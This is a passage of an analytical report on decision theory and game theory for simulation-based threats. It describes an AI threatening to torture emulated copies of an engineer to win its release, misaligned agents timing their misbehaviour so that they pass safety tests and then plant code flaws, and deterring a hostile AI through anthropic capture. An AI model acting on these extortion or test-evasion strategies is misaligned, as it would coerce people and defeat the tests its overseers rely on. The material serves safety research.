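| Only himself | 0.999 against 0.1: give in | 0.999 against 0.1: give in | Refuse, if he chose his policy as the original |
| Himself and the outside world | 0.999 against 0.1: give in | 0.999 against 100: refuse | Refuse, if he chose his policy as the original |
| Himself, the outside world and every copy | 0.999 against 0.1: give in | 999 against 100: give in | Depends on whether a policy of refusal prevents the threat |

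Causal decision theory and choosing the best policy disagree partly because of what the copies want. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about who he is can follow the best policy. Their model has a single measure of success for the whole sequence of events, so the copies aren't competing with the original. The engineer and his copies may be competing, since each wants to avoid being tortured himself. Cooper and colleagues also find cases in which no reasonable beliefs about who he is always make causal decision theory compatible with the best policy. In these cases, a tiny change in his policy can suddenly change what others do.

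Alexander suggests that exact copies might share one consciousness until their experiences differ. If so, a single decision might control the original and all the copies. Even a causal decision theorist would then have to count the whole loss from releasing the AI. Nobody knows whether consciousness works this way, and Neal doubts that simulated and real people have to make the same choice. They could all decide to roll dice, for example, and get different results.

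Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which randomizing helps. The predictor runs three simulations and goes by what the majority choose. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one. Randomizing wouldn't help the engineer in the same way. If the engineer and the copies all give in with the same probability, raising that probability increases the expected loss from the AI's release and reduces the expected number of tortured copies, both at constant rates. Unless the two effects exactly balance, the best probability is therefore either zero or one.

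### Threats that depend on good news

Evidential decision theory has a weakness that a blackmailer could exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only in one of two cases:

- There are no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she gets the letter.
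- There are termites, and she won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean she has no termites. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, even though paying can't affect whether there are termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar example involving a scandal and a payment of $100 million.

In the nastier variant of Armstrong's puzzle, the AI tortures the simulated beings whatever they answer. This threat relies on the same sort of reasoning. A causal decision theorist would ignore it, even if he would give in when his own answer could save him.

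### Whether the AI would carry out the threat

The calculations so far assume that the AI will torture any copy who refuses. If the probability of this is *t*, the engineer should replace *qH* with *qtH*. With *q* at 0.999, *H* at 1 and *L* at 100, a causal decision theorist should give in only if *t* is more than about 10%.

There is a good reason to think *t* is low, since torturing copies after a refusal wouldn't free the AI. A kidnapper might still hurt a hostage after a refusal to make his next threat more believable, but other people can find out what he did. Nobody outside the computer can see whether the AI tortured its copies, and it could fake a convincing recording to show the next guard. Torturing them would therefore do little for its reputation.

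The AI could bind itself in advance, for example by starting a program that tortures every copy who refuses and then giving up the ability to stop it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out a general difficulty: a way to make promises believable may also make threats believable. Ransomware is more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. The engineer's AI would likewise benefit from committing to both its threat and its promise, because a copy also needs some assurance that giving in will save him.

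But the commitment can't influence the engineer unless he knows about it. If the AI offers to show him its code, he has a good reason not to look. The AI could reply that it has also committed to torturing anyone who won't look, but he would have only its word for that. Even if he looks, he may not understand the code, and if he is a copy, the AI controls what he sees.

If torturing the copies takes very few resources, the AI still needs a motive, but a slight one may be enough, such as a small chance that the torture will help with some later threat. The threat is somewhat more believable if the copies are already running, because the AI has already done the work of creating them and may have set the torture to start automatically.

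The original can still switch the computer off. If the computer runs the copies at normal speed and he switches it off an hour after refusing, each copy can suffer for at most an hour, instead of the thousand years in Armstrong's puzzle. To fit a thousand years into that hour, the AI would have to run every copy nearly nine million times faster than real life. It could also threaten to torture the copies later, on other computers, if it ever escapes some other way.

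These doubts don't protect the engineer if there are enough copies. Suppose he is a causal decision theorist and is certain that there are a million copies. If *H* is 1 and *L* is 100, he should give in even if *t* is only slightly more than one in ten thousand.

### Why the engineer can't verify the copies

The engineer could ask the AI to prove that it has copied him. It might show him a transcript of a supposed copy having the same conversation, but a behavioural model could have produced that. Even if he could examine the computer's memory, he probably wouldn't know what an emulation of a person looks like.

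Aaronson's childhood friend suggests a better test. The engineer thinks of 20 people whom he has never mentioned to the AI or written about anywhere. He secretly writes down whether each name has an even number of letters, then asks the AI to guess. An AI with no access to his memories should get about half right, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right by luck. An AI running an exact emulation could find the answers in the copy's memory.

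If the AI does badly, he has strong evidence that the copies don't exist, because an AI that had them would have reason to pass. If it gets every answer right, it probably has access to his memories, but it may not be running a million copies, or any conscious copy. He might also regret asking, since a pass makes the threat more believable.

### A policy of refusal

The engineer could decide in advance never to give in to threats. An AI that could predict this would know that threatening him was pointless.

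Yudkowsky and Soares make the case with an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

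A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows this and targets him. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Someone who follows it asks what would happen if his current reasoning led to each possible answer everywhere that reasoning takes place. *Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the same idea to every system carrying out the same decision procedure. If this reasoning led to refusal, the blackmailer would also predict refusal and wouldn't start the program. He therefore refuses, and she doesn't target him.

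A policy of refusing can be worth keeping even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he would lose by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that he should refuse even after he has the blackmail letter in hand and knows she was wrong about him. If the error rate is above 0.1%, he should pay.

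Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's advice to refuse blackmail insane. Suppose you could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay, because you are already being blackmailed, even though people who refuse may be less likely to face blackmail. Functional decision theory also requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different answer from the one it gives, and Schwarz points out that nobody has a good account of how to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem.

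Schwarz admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises. But both sides can agree that it would be useful to be known in advance as someone who refuses. Schwarz suggests that pride could make someone refuse, because a person who would rather suffer than submit has an ordinary reason to do so. The engineer's employer could also require several people's approval to release the AI, so that he couldn't let it out alone even if he panicked and gave in.

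### Where a policy of refusal can fail

Mechanical blackmail is risky for the blackmailer because publication would cost her $1 million too. The AI loses almost nothing by sending the engineer a message, so it might threaten him even if it expected him to refuse. If the engineer switched the AI off whenever it made a threat, it would have a reason not to make one. This works only if the AI cares about being switched off and knows that he would do it.

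The AI may also be wrong about him. Suppose it threatens a fraction *e* of people who have a policy of refusal, and tortures *N* copies of each one it threatens. Someone who cares equally about every copy should keep the policy only if *eNH* is less than *L*. With *H* at 1 and *L* at 100, *e* has to be less than about 10% for 999 copies, and less than 0.01% for a million. Most people couldn't be sure that a real AI was that accurate, or that they would refuse when the time came.

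An AI that predicts people by simulating them may have to threaten a copy of the engineer in a trial run to find out how he would respond. The engineer could then be that copy. If so, refusing would cause the AI to give up its plan, which is a reason to refuse even under causal decision theory. But this helps only if the AI doesn't torture the people in its trial runs.

In the most troubling case, both sides commit. The engineer resolves to refuse no matter what the AI does, and the AI resolves to carry out its threats even if he has resolved to refuse. If both keep their word, the AI stays where it is and the copies suffer. Each side therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* credits Daniel Kokotajlo with describing this as a "commitment race". It can reward whoever commits fastest, even if they haven't thought carefully about the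 commitment.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a threat. Suppose an AI is already torturing people and offers to stop in exchange for its freedom. If it started the torture in order to make this offer, a policy of refusing threats should cover the offer. If it would have tortured them anyway, the offer is more like a trade. To tell which, the engineer would have to know what the AI would have done with no hope of influencing him.

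### Opposed threats and Pascal's mugging

Somebody else could try to cancel the AI's threat with an opposite one. This happens in the brain race that worries Elga, where Dr. Evil threatens brains that surrender and the Philosophy Defense Force threatens those that don't. In a kinder version, raised in discussion of Armstrong's puzzle, people promise to one day run far more copies of the engineer and reward every copy who refuses. If the engineer believed this promise, he should expect a reward for refusing rather than torture.

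This promise has the same weakness as the threat. Once the engineer has refused, nobody needs to use a vast amount of computing power to reward his copies. The promised rewards would also have to be good enough, or numerous enough, to outweigh the torture.

For all the engineer knows, some unknown being will torture him if he gives in. This possibility would cancel out the AI's threat only if the two balanced almost exactly. Suppose he gives the AI's threat a probability of one in a million and the opposite threat a probability of 0.9 in a million. If the torture is ten billion times as bad as the unit used for *H* so far, the net expected harm from refusing is still 1,000, ten times the loss from releasing the AI. The AI's message is at least slight evidence for its threat, so he has no reason to expect an exact balance.

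This resembles a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. He is almost certainly lying. But if you multiply the harm by its probability, he can make the result as large as he likes by naming a bigger number, unless the probability you assign to his threat falls at least as fast as the number grows. Nearly everyone thinks you should keep your money, but they disagree about why.

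The AI can use the same trick on the engineer by claiming more copies or longer torture. His credence that he is a copy can't rise above 100%, but there is no obvious limit to how bad the AI can say the torture will be. He could cap how much any harm counts in his decisions, but if the torture of a thousand people already reached the cap, he would have to treat the torture of a million as no worse.

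Unlike the stranger's victim, he can also estimate a limit on how much suffering the AI can simulate. The stranger claims powers that nobody can measure, but the AI runs on a particular computer. If that computer can run at most a million people at normal speed, and the original switches it off within an hour, the copies can suffer for a total of about 114 years, even if the AI threatened them with a billion. This limit is only as reliable as his beliefs about the computer, and it doesn't cover what the AI might do if it escaped later.

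## Game theory: what changes when one side can simulate the other

Decision theorists usually assume that the predictor in Newcomb's problem always makes a prediction and always fills the boxes by the same rule. An AI that can simulate people, by contrast, can decide whether a simulation is worth the computing time and what to do with the result. The person it might simulate can take this into account. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way.

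Game theory's central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and you may not be able to tell from the theory which one to expect. Players can also randomize, as a goalkeeper does to keep penalty takers from predicting the next dive.

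### Paying to find out what the other side will do

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she leaves her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

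Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and learn whether it will cooperate. The AI either can't tell that this is a simulation or can't act on the knowledge. It isn't an equilibrium for Alice always to check and Bobble always to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by not checking, and then Bobble would do better to steal.

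In the equilibrium where Alice sometimes checks, both sides randomize:

- Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 for certain. Stealing earns $150,000, but only in the one case in six when Alice hasn't checked, which is also $25,000 on average. Bobble therefore has no reason to prefer either.
- Bobble steals 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 7% × $100,000, or $7,000, which is exactly the price of checking. She has no reason to prefer either.

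Alice gains 93% × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000.

Making the simulation cheaper does not make Alice check more often, because how often she has to check depends on what Bobble could gain by stealing, and the programmer's fee doesn't affect that. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still check five times in six, but Bobble would steal only 1% of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750.

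Simulation makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects Bobble to steal at least 72% of the time, paying $7,000 for at most a 28% chance of earning $25,000 isn't worthwhile, so she walks away without checking, as she would without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of games in which both players would gain if the simulated one could commit in advance. In these games, a cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium better for both players than any they had before.

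### How simulation can do harm

Suppose somebody pays Alice to simulate Bobble, so that the fee is negative. She will always do it, and Bobble knows she will see its choice before she makes hers. Bobble is then like Schelling's house buyer, who shows the seller a signed contract before they agree on a price. The simulated player has in effect moved first and committed itself, and the simulator can only choose the best reply.

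Being able to simulate the other player can leave the simulator worse off, because it in effect lets the other player move first, which is often an advantage. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the simulated player has one action that is better for him whatever the other player does. Without simulation, she expects him to take that action, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. If he knows that she will simulate him before choosing, he can pick his other action, and her best reply then gives her 1 and him 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and optional.

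If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. An example is a game that one player wins by guessing the number the other has chosen.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose a man and a woman could start a business that would earn each of them 100. He would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and she would go to prison if she guessed wrong, so it is safe for him to join her. But if she can easily simulate him choosing the password, she will learn it and steal his money. He can foresee this, so he refuses to join, and neither of them earns the 100.

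### A threat to someone the AI can simulate

Kovařík and colleagues mention threats only briefly. The example below applies their model to a threat, with payoffs invented for this report. An AI decides whether to threaten a person, and the person decides whether he would comply. If the AI makes the threat and he refuses, the punishment follows automatically.

| | The person would comply | The person would refuse |
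|---|---|---|
| The AI threatens him | AI 10, person −10 | AI −1, person −20 |
| The AI makes no threat | AI 0, person 0 | AI 0, person 0 |

In one equilibrium without simulation, the AI threatens and the person complies, because he would lose 20 by refusing and only 10 by complying. In another, the person is ready to refuse and the AI leaves him alone, because it would lose 1 if its threat failed. Each side would like to convince the other that they are in the equilibrium it prefers.

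If somebody subsidises the simulation, the AI always runs it before deciding whether to threaten the person. It makes the threat only if it finds that he would comply, in which case he loses 10. He loses nothing if he would refuse, so he should be someone who refuses, and the equilibrium with the threat disappears.

Without a subsidy, that equilibrium remains, even if the simulation is free. An AI that is sure the person will comply learns nothing by simulating him, so it has no reason to do so. The person knows that the threat is coming whatever he would do, so he complies. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes remains an equilibrium when simulation is available at a cost of zero or more.

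If running a simulation uses no resources, even a slight doubt about whether the person will comply gives the AI a reason to run one. But the simulation is worth little, since it only saves the AI from making a threat that fails. If a failed threat lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that he will refuse, the simulation is worth 5% × 1, or 0.05. If he would also switch the AI off when he refused, and this lowered its payoff by 100, the simulation would be worth 5.

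The person also isn't guaranteed to benefit when simulating him reduces the AI's payoff only slightly. If the reduction is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the AI simulates him half the time and threatens him without simulating him the other half, while he refuses 10% of the time. He loses 10 on average, the same as if he always complied. He is safe only if the AI simulates him before every threat.

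A subsidy that ensured careful simulation would be hard to arrange. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, point out that someone paid to run a simulation will be tempted to save effort by doing it carelessly. A person who wants the AI to know that he would refuse can at least make himself easy to predict.

The protection also depends on the assumption, made throughout the 2023 paper, that once the simulator has seen what the other player will do, it always chooses the reply that is best for itself. In the example, an AI that sees a refusal gives up. Suppose it had instead bound itself to threaten everyone, whatever the simulation showed. The person would then lose 20 by refusing and 10 by complying, so he should comply. By committing itself in advance, the AI would have moved first after all. The paper acknowledges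 that the assumption limits where its results apply, and an AI making threats would have a strong motive to break it. The policy of refusal discussed under decision theory has the same weakness.

The payoffs also leave out any harm to an emulation when the AI threatens it in a trial run to find out what the person would do.

### Random choices that the simulator can't predict

In the 2023 model, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it decides by tossing a coin, whereas in the 2024 paper she learns only the probabilities. For example, if a program playing rock, paper, scissors picks each move at random with equal probability, someone who can predict its next move will win every game, but someone who knows only the probabilities has no advantage.

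This is enough to make simulation useless in a simple trust game. Bob offers to invest Alice's $100,000 through a robot that acts for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000, and if it cheats, Bob takes all of Alice's money. She can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If he replaced it with one that cheats 1% of the time, Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the probability of cooperation until it reaches 100/120, or about 83%, where her expected profit from trusting the robot is zero. At 85%, she would earn just enough to cover the $2,000 cost of the simulation. But once she has paid, she can't get that money back, so Bob has no reason to stop at 85%. Alice can foresee that she won't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't buy the simulation, and without it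 she doesn't trust him.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she has a safer arrangement, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it cheats. Bob wants her full trust, but she will prefer the safer arrangement if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. At 88%, full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, which is more than the simulation costs. There is then an equilibrium in which both make a profit. Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally sends one that always cheats, while Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes chooses the safer arrangement without simulating.

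Unpredictability can also protect privacy. The business partner in the earlier example can safely join the business if he picks his password with a random number generator that nobody can predict. A simulation would then reveal how he chooses passwords but not which one he will get.

In the threat example, a person can deter the AI even if he might lose his nerve. If the AI sees that he would refuse with probability *r*, its expected payoff from threatening him is 10(1 − *r*) − *r*. This is negative when *r* is above 10/11, so a person who would refuse 92% of the time is as safe as one who always would, provided the AI simulates him first. But the equilibrium in which the AI threatens and he complies still exists. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when this kind of simulation is available at any positive cost.

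### Simulations inside simulations

In the cases so far, only one side has simulated the other, and neither has had reason to doubt whether it was real. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, by Kovarik and colleagues, shows how such doubt could lead two AI agents to cooperate.

Their agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. (These numbers are illustrative.)

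A device simulates the two agents playing the game and shows them the result before they choose. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect. Having watched a simulation, they know that they are real, so nobody else will react to what they do.

Now suppose that the simulated agents have the device too, as do the agents in their simulation, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a 1% chance each time of not running another simulation. The agents at the deepest level choose without having seen anything. The agents one level up see what they did and then choose, and this repeats at each level up to the real agents. On average there are 99 simulations for each real game. All the agents, including the simulated ones, care only about the result of the real game, so a threat to torture them inside the simulation, like the one in Elga's story,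 would not affect them.

An agent that has watched, say, twelve simulations doesn't know whether anyone is watching it in turn. There is a 1% chance that it is real and a 99% chance that it is simulated. Suppose that both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless you have seen somebody defect". An agent that cooperates can expect 3 in the real game. If it defects, it gets 5 in the 1% of cases in which it is real. In the other 99%, the agents above see what it did and they all defect, so the real game pays 1. The average is

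0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04.

So the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the device's chance of stopping is no more than 50%.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, in which the same two players meet repeatedly without knowing which meeting will be the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first meeting and reality to the last. An agent here cooperates because it may be inside a simulation that the real agents are watching, whereas a player in an ordinary repeated game cooperates because the other might retaliate next time.

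The 1% is the same under SIA and under SSA with the narrow reference class, the two rules that led to such different answers for the engineer. At most one pair of agents can see exactly twelve simulations in any one run of the device, so each possible world contains either one such pair or none. The two rules differ only in how they weigh worlds with more than one.

Another approach is to let each player's program simulate the other's separately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs that usually simulate their opponent but have a small chance of acting without simulating, which ensures that the simulations eventually stop. This works for two players, but with three, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Joint simulation avoids this problem because all the players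 use the same chain of simulations.

Doubt about being real can also support extortion. One agent could demand that the other always cooperate, while it defects whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by ten and cooperates otherwise. If the other ever disobeys, the extorter defects forever. With the payoffs above, the victim submits because it gets about 2.7 on average by doing so and about 1 by resisting. The extorter could also impose much worse terms, because any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, provided the device is unlikely enough to stop. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

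Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to do more good than harm in practice, because each player would have to agree to use it and would agree only if they expected to gain. This reasoning would not apply to an AI that could emulate people without their permission.

A known limit on the number of simulations would make cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravel. Suppose the device can run at most twenty simulations. Agents that have seen twenty know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that have seen nineteen know that anyone above them will defect whatever they do, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest. Every real computer has some limit, but cooperation need not unravel if the agents don't know the limit.

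### Tests that the agent can't remember

In recursive simulation, an agent sees the results of the simulations below it, but in an ordinary test it may see no such results. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains how to model this. The copy that acts in the real world usually doesn't know what the copies in the tests saw or did. If you treat all the copies as one agent that makes several decisions, that agent has forgotten its earlier decisions, which game theorists call imperfect recall.

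*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent wants to do something that its tester considers bad. Doing it in the real world is worth 10 to the agent, and behaving well there is worth 1. Before deploying the agent, the tester has an 80% chance of running a test and, if the agent passes, an 80% chance of running another. If the agent behaves badly in a test, it gets nothing. The agent can't tell tests from reality and doesn't remember earlier tests.

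If the agent could recognize the tests, it would pass them all, misbehave afterwards and get 10. Since it can't, all it can choose is a single probability *g* of behaving well on every occasion. Its chance of getting through the tests is 0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*², and its average payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*).

Always misbehaving gives the agent a payoff of 2, and always behaving well gives it 1. It does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which gives it about 2.4. The tester then catches it about half the time, and if it reaches the real world, it behaves well there more often than not. It has to randomize because it can't plan to behave well in the tests and badly afterwards. An agent that remembered everything would never need to randomize when nobody else was making strategic choices.

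The agent could also get stuck on a worse policy. Suppose it follows causal decision theory and expects to misbehave on every other occasion. If it is in the real world, behaving well this once would reduce its payoff by 9. If it is in the first test, it would pass, but it would probably face another test and fail. Behaving well once would lower its average payoff by 0.2, so it goes on misbehaving and gets 2 instead of 2.4. An agent that followed evidential decision theory and regarded this choice as settling what it does on every occasion would choose the 55%.

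The 2023 paper describes how decision theories fit with rules for self-locating belief in games of this kind. An agent that has found the best policy will see no reason to depart from it if the agent combines causal decision theory with a rule like SIA, or evidential decision theory with a rule like SSA with the narrow reference class. But the paper also proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

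More tests make misbehaviour riskier for an AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that writes code and wants to plant security flaws in it. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no planted flaws, uses the AI for 10,000 real tasks. If the AI can't distinguish tests from real work and cares only about how many flaws it plants in real work, its best strategy is to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real work. An AI that could recognize every test would plant a flaw in all 10,000 real tasks.

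The tests therefore have two benefits, which *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls screening and disciplining. Screening catches misaligned agents before the tester uses them, and disciplining makes the ones that screening misses behave better. For example, suppose that the agent's payoff is -1 for behaving well in the real world, 3 for misbehaving there and 0 for not being used. It would be willing to behave well up to 75% of the time in order to be used. If good behaviour helps the tester as much as bad behaviour hurts her, she gains from using any agent that behaves well more than half the time. She might therefore prefer a disciplined but misaligned agent to no agent.

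The tester gets the full benefit of disciplining only if she commits in advance to how she will respond to the results. She can screen agents without committing, as long as they forget their earlier tests. If they remember those tests, she could try varying the number of tests at random so that they can't tell when testing has ended. But this works only if she sometimes uses an agent that she expects to misbehave if it is misaligned, and she would have no reason to do that without a commitment.

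All this can fail if the agent occasionally sees something that could occur only in the real world. The 2025 paper shows that if such signs are common enough, the agent may do best to behave well whenever it is unsure and wait for one before misbehaving, in which case it will pass any number of tests. If signs that give away a test are common instead, an ambiguous situation is probably real, so the agent may misbehave in one that turns out to be a test and get caught. The paper warns against reading too much into such simple models, for example by concluding that enough tests could make the harm from a misaligned AI as small as you like.

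### What would have to be true of people

These theorems are about agents whose code somebody else can run. The simulation games are the easiest to apply to a person, because they require only that the simulator can predict him. According to the 2024 paper, its results also apply to other ways of predicting an agent, so a behavioural model of the engineer could be enough.

The theorems assume perfect predictions, but the threat example still works if the predictions are only fairly good. Suppose the AI's predictions are wrong with probability *e*, and it threatens only the people it expects to comply. Someone who would refuse loses 20*e* on average, and someone who would comply loses 10(1 − *e*), so refusing is better as long as *e* is less than one third. But people have a reason to refuse only if they believe that the AI predicts their response before each threat and drops the threat when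 it expects a refusal.

The person the AI simulates must also be the person it later deals with. With software, the 2023 paper raises the concern that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. A person changes even without trying to deceive anyone. He may be resolute when the AI studies him on Monday and exhausted when the threat arrives on Friday, or a talk with his sister may have changed his mind.

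Recursive simulation and the models of testing need much more than a behavioural model, because they depend on the person's doubt about whether he is real. A behavioural model has no experiences, so it can't create that doubt. Somebody would have to be able to emulate him, and he would have to believe that they could. He would also have to be unable to tell the simulation from reality, and to remember nothing of any earlier tests.

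The agents in these models also want the same thing whether they are simulated or not. A designer could build an AI that way, by making it care only about the real world. But an emulation of the engineer might care more about the next hour of his own life than about a game outside the simulation, which he will never see. He would then have no reason to play his part in the chain.

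## Deterring an AI by making it doubt that its world is real

People might also use this kind of doubt to restrain an AI. Suppose a hostile AI has escaped and nobody is strong enough to punish it. It might still spare people in case its world is a simulation that someone built to see how it treats them. Rolf Nelson developed this idea on a blog that includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

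### Nelson's promise

In Nelson's example, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build a hostile one by mistake, but nobody else knows which of them is competent. They toss a coin to decide who builds, which gives humanity a 50% chance of getting a friendly AI.

Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build a copy of the hostile AI that Bob would have built, and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. If the copy takes over its simulated world but leaves people reasonably free, it will keep receiving its reward. Otherwise the friendly AI will switch it off.

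Nelson sets the value to the hostile AI of a ruthless takeover at 1 if its world is real and 0 if it is in the simulation. Sparing people costs it very little, so restraint is worth 0.999 in either case. If *p* is its credence that it is in the simulation, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *p* on average, and restraint is better when

0.999 > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.001.

The coin toss makes *p* about one half, far more than the AI needs. If Bob wins, the real hostile AI reasons as the copy would have and also spares people.

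Nelson's hostile AI is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that favours explanations that can be written as short computer programs. Each extra bit of program halves an explanation's weight. "I am in Alice's simulation" may take a few more bits to express than "Bob won", but the deterrent works as long as the difference is less than about ten bits, or a factor of about 1,000 in weight. The agent also assigns zero value to any future it can't compute, so it would ignore the promise if Alice's AI were too complicated for it to predict.

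Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever give in to such an argument, but thought an AI might. He called it a possible last line of defence, with a small chance of working, and listed six ways it could fail:

- The AI destroys the world before it thinks about simulations.
- Its reasoning is flawed in a way that makes it reject the possibility.
- Its creators, sure that their own world is real, program it to assume the same.
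- It comes from an evolutionary process that favoured AIs that act as if they are not in a simulation.
- It makes a large number of simulated copies of itself.
- It cares only about things outside any simulation, or has a goal of never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it.

Nelson considered the AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. In the last two, it is not necessarily making a mistake.

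He thought the promise was worth making if keeping it would take no more than about 0.001% of humanity's future resources. If it took that much, the promise would still be worthwhile if it lowered a 50% chance of destruction to just under 49.9995%. Two months after publishing the example, he came across Elga's paper and recognized a similar approach, with a human in place of the AI. He guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's position.

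### Anthropic capture

Bostrom called a related idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines it as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. The method doesn't require anyone to promise the AI anything. Habdank (2026) writes in *A testable framework for AI alignment* that Bostrom had in mind an AI with modest goals that are easy to satisfy. Such an AI loses little by sharing the world, whereas one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips gives up potential paperclips with every planet it leaves alone.

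Without a promise, the AI has to guess what its simulators want, and they may not want it to be kind. Habdank cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others.

### Ten planets for one

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, has argued that arguments about simulations won't make a superintelligent AI spare humanity. He pointed out, for example, that people can't get an AI to give them half the universe by promising it less than half in return. Matolcsi (2024) replies in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* with a version of the argument in which people ask the AI for much less than they offer it.

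Suppose people build a friendly superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They then simulate many societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. If a hostile AI takes over one of these simulations, it can earn ten real planets by binding itself never to harm the people there and leaving them free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it refuses, it can expect at most a server to run on.

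Suppose an AI wants as many real paperclips as possible, and that by sparing people it loses one planet if its world is real but gains ten if its world is a simulation. If it assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation, it should spare them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI's credence that it is in a simulation may depend on which rule it uses for self-locating belief. Suppose it thinks people had a 5% chance of succeeding and would then have run a million simulations of it. Its credence that it is in one of them is 5% under SSA with the narrow reference class, so it refuses, but above 99.99% under SIA, so it accepts. If the reward were 20 planets, it would accept under either rule, because it would need a credence of only 1/21, or about 4.8%.

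Soares objected in the comments that the number of simulations makes no difference by itself. For an AI that adds up paperclips across all the worlds that might exist, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi agrees about that kind of AI, but doubts that the first AI to take over will reason so neatly. An AI that bases its decisions on how likely it is to be in a simulation might still respond to the number of simulations.

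### Whether the AI could tell

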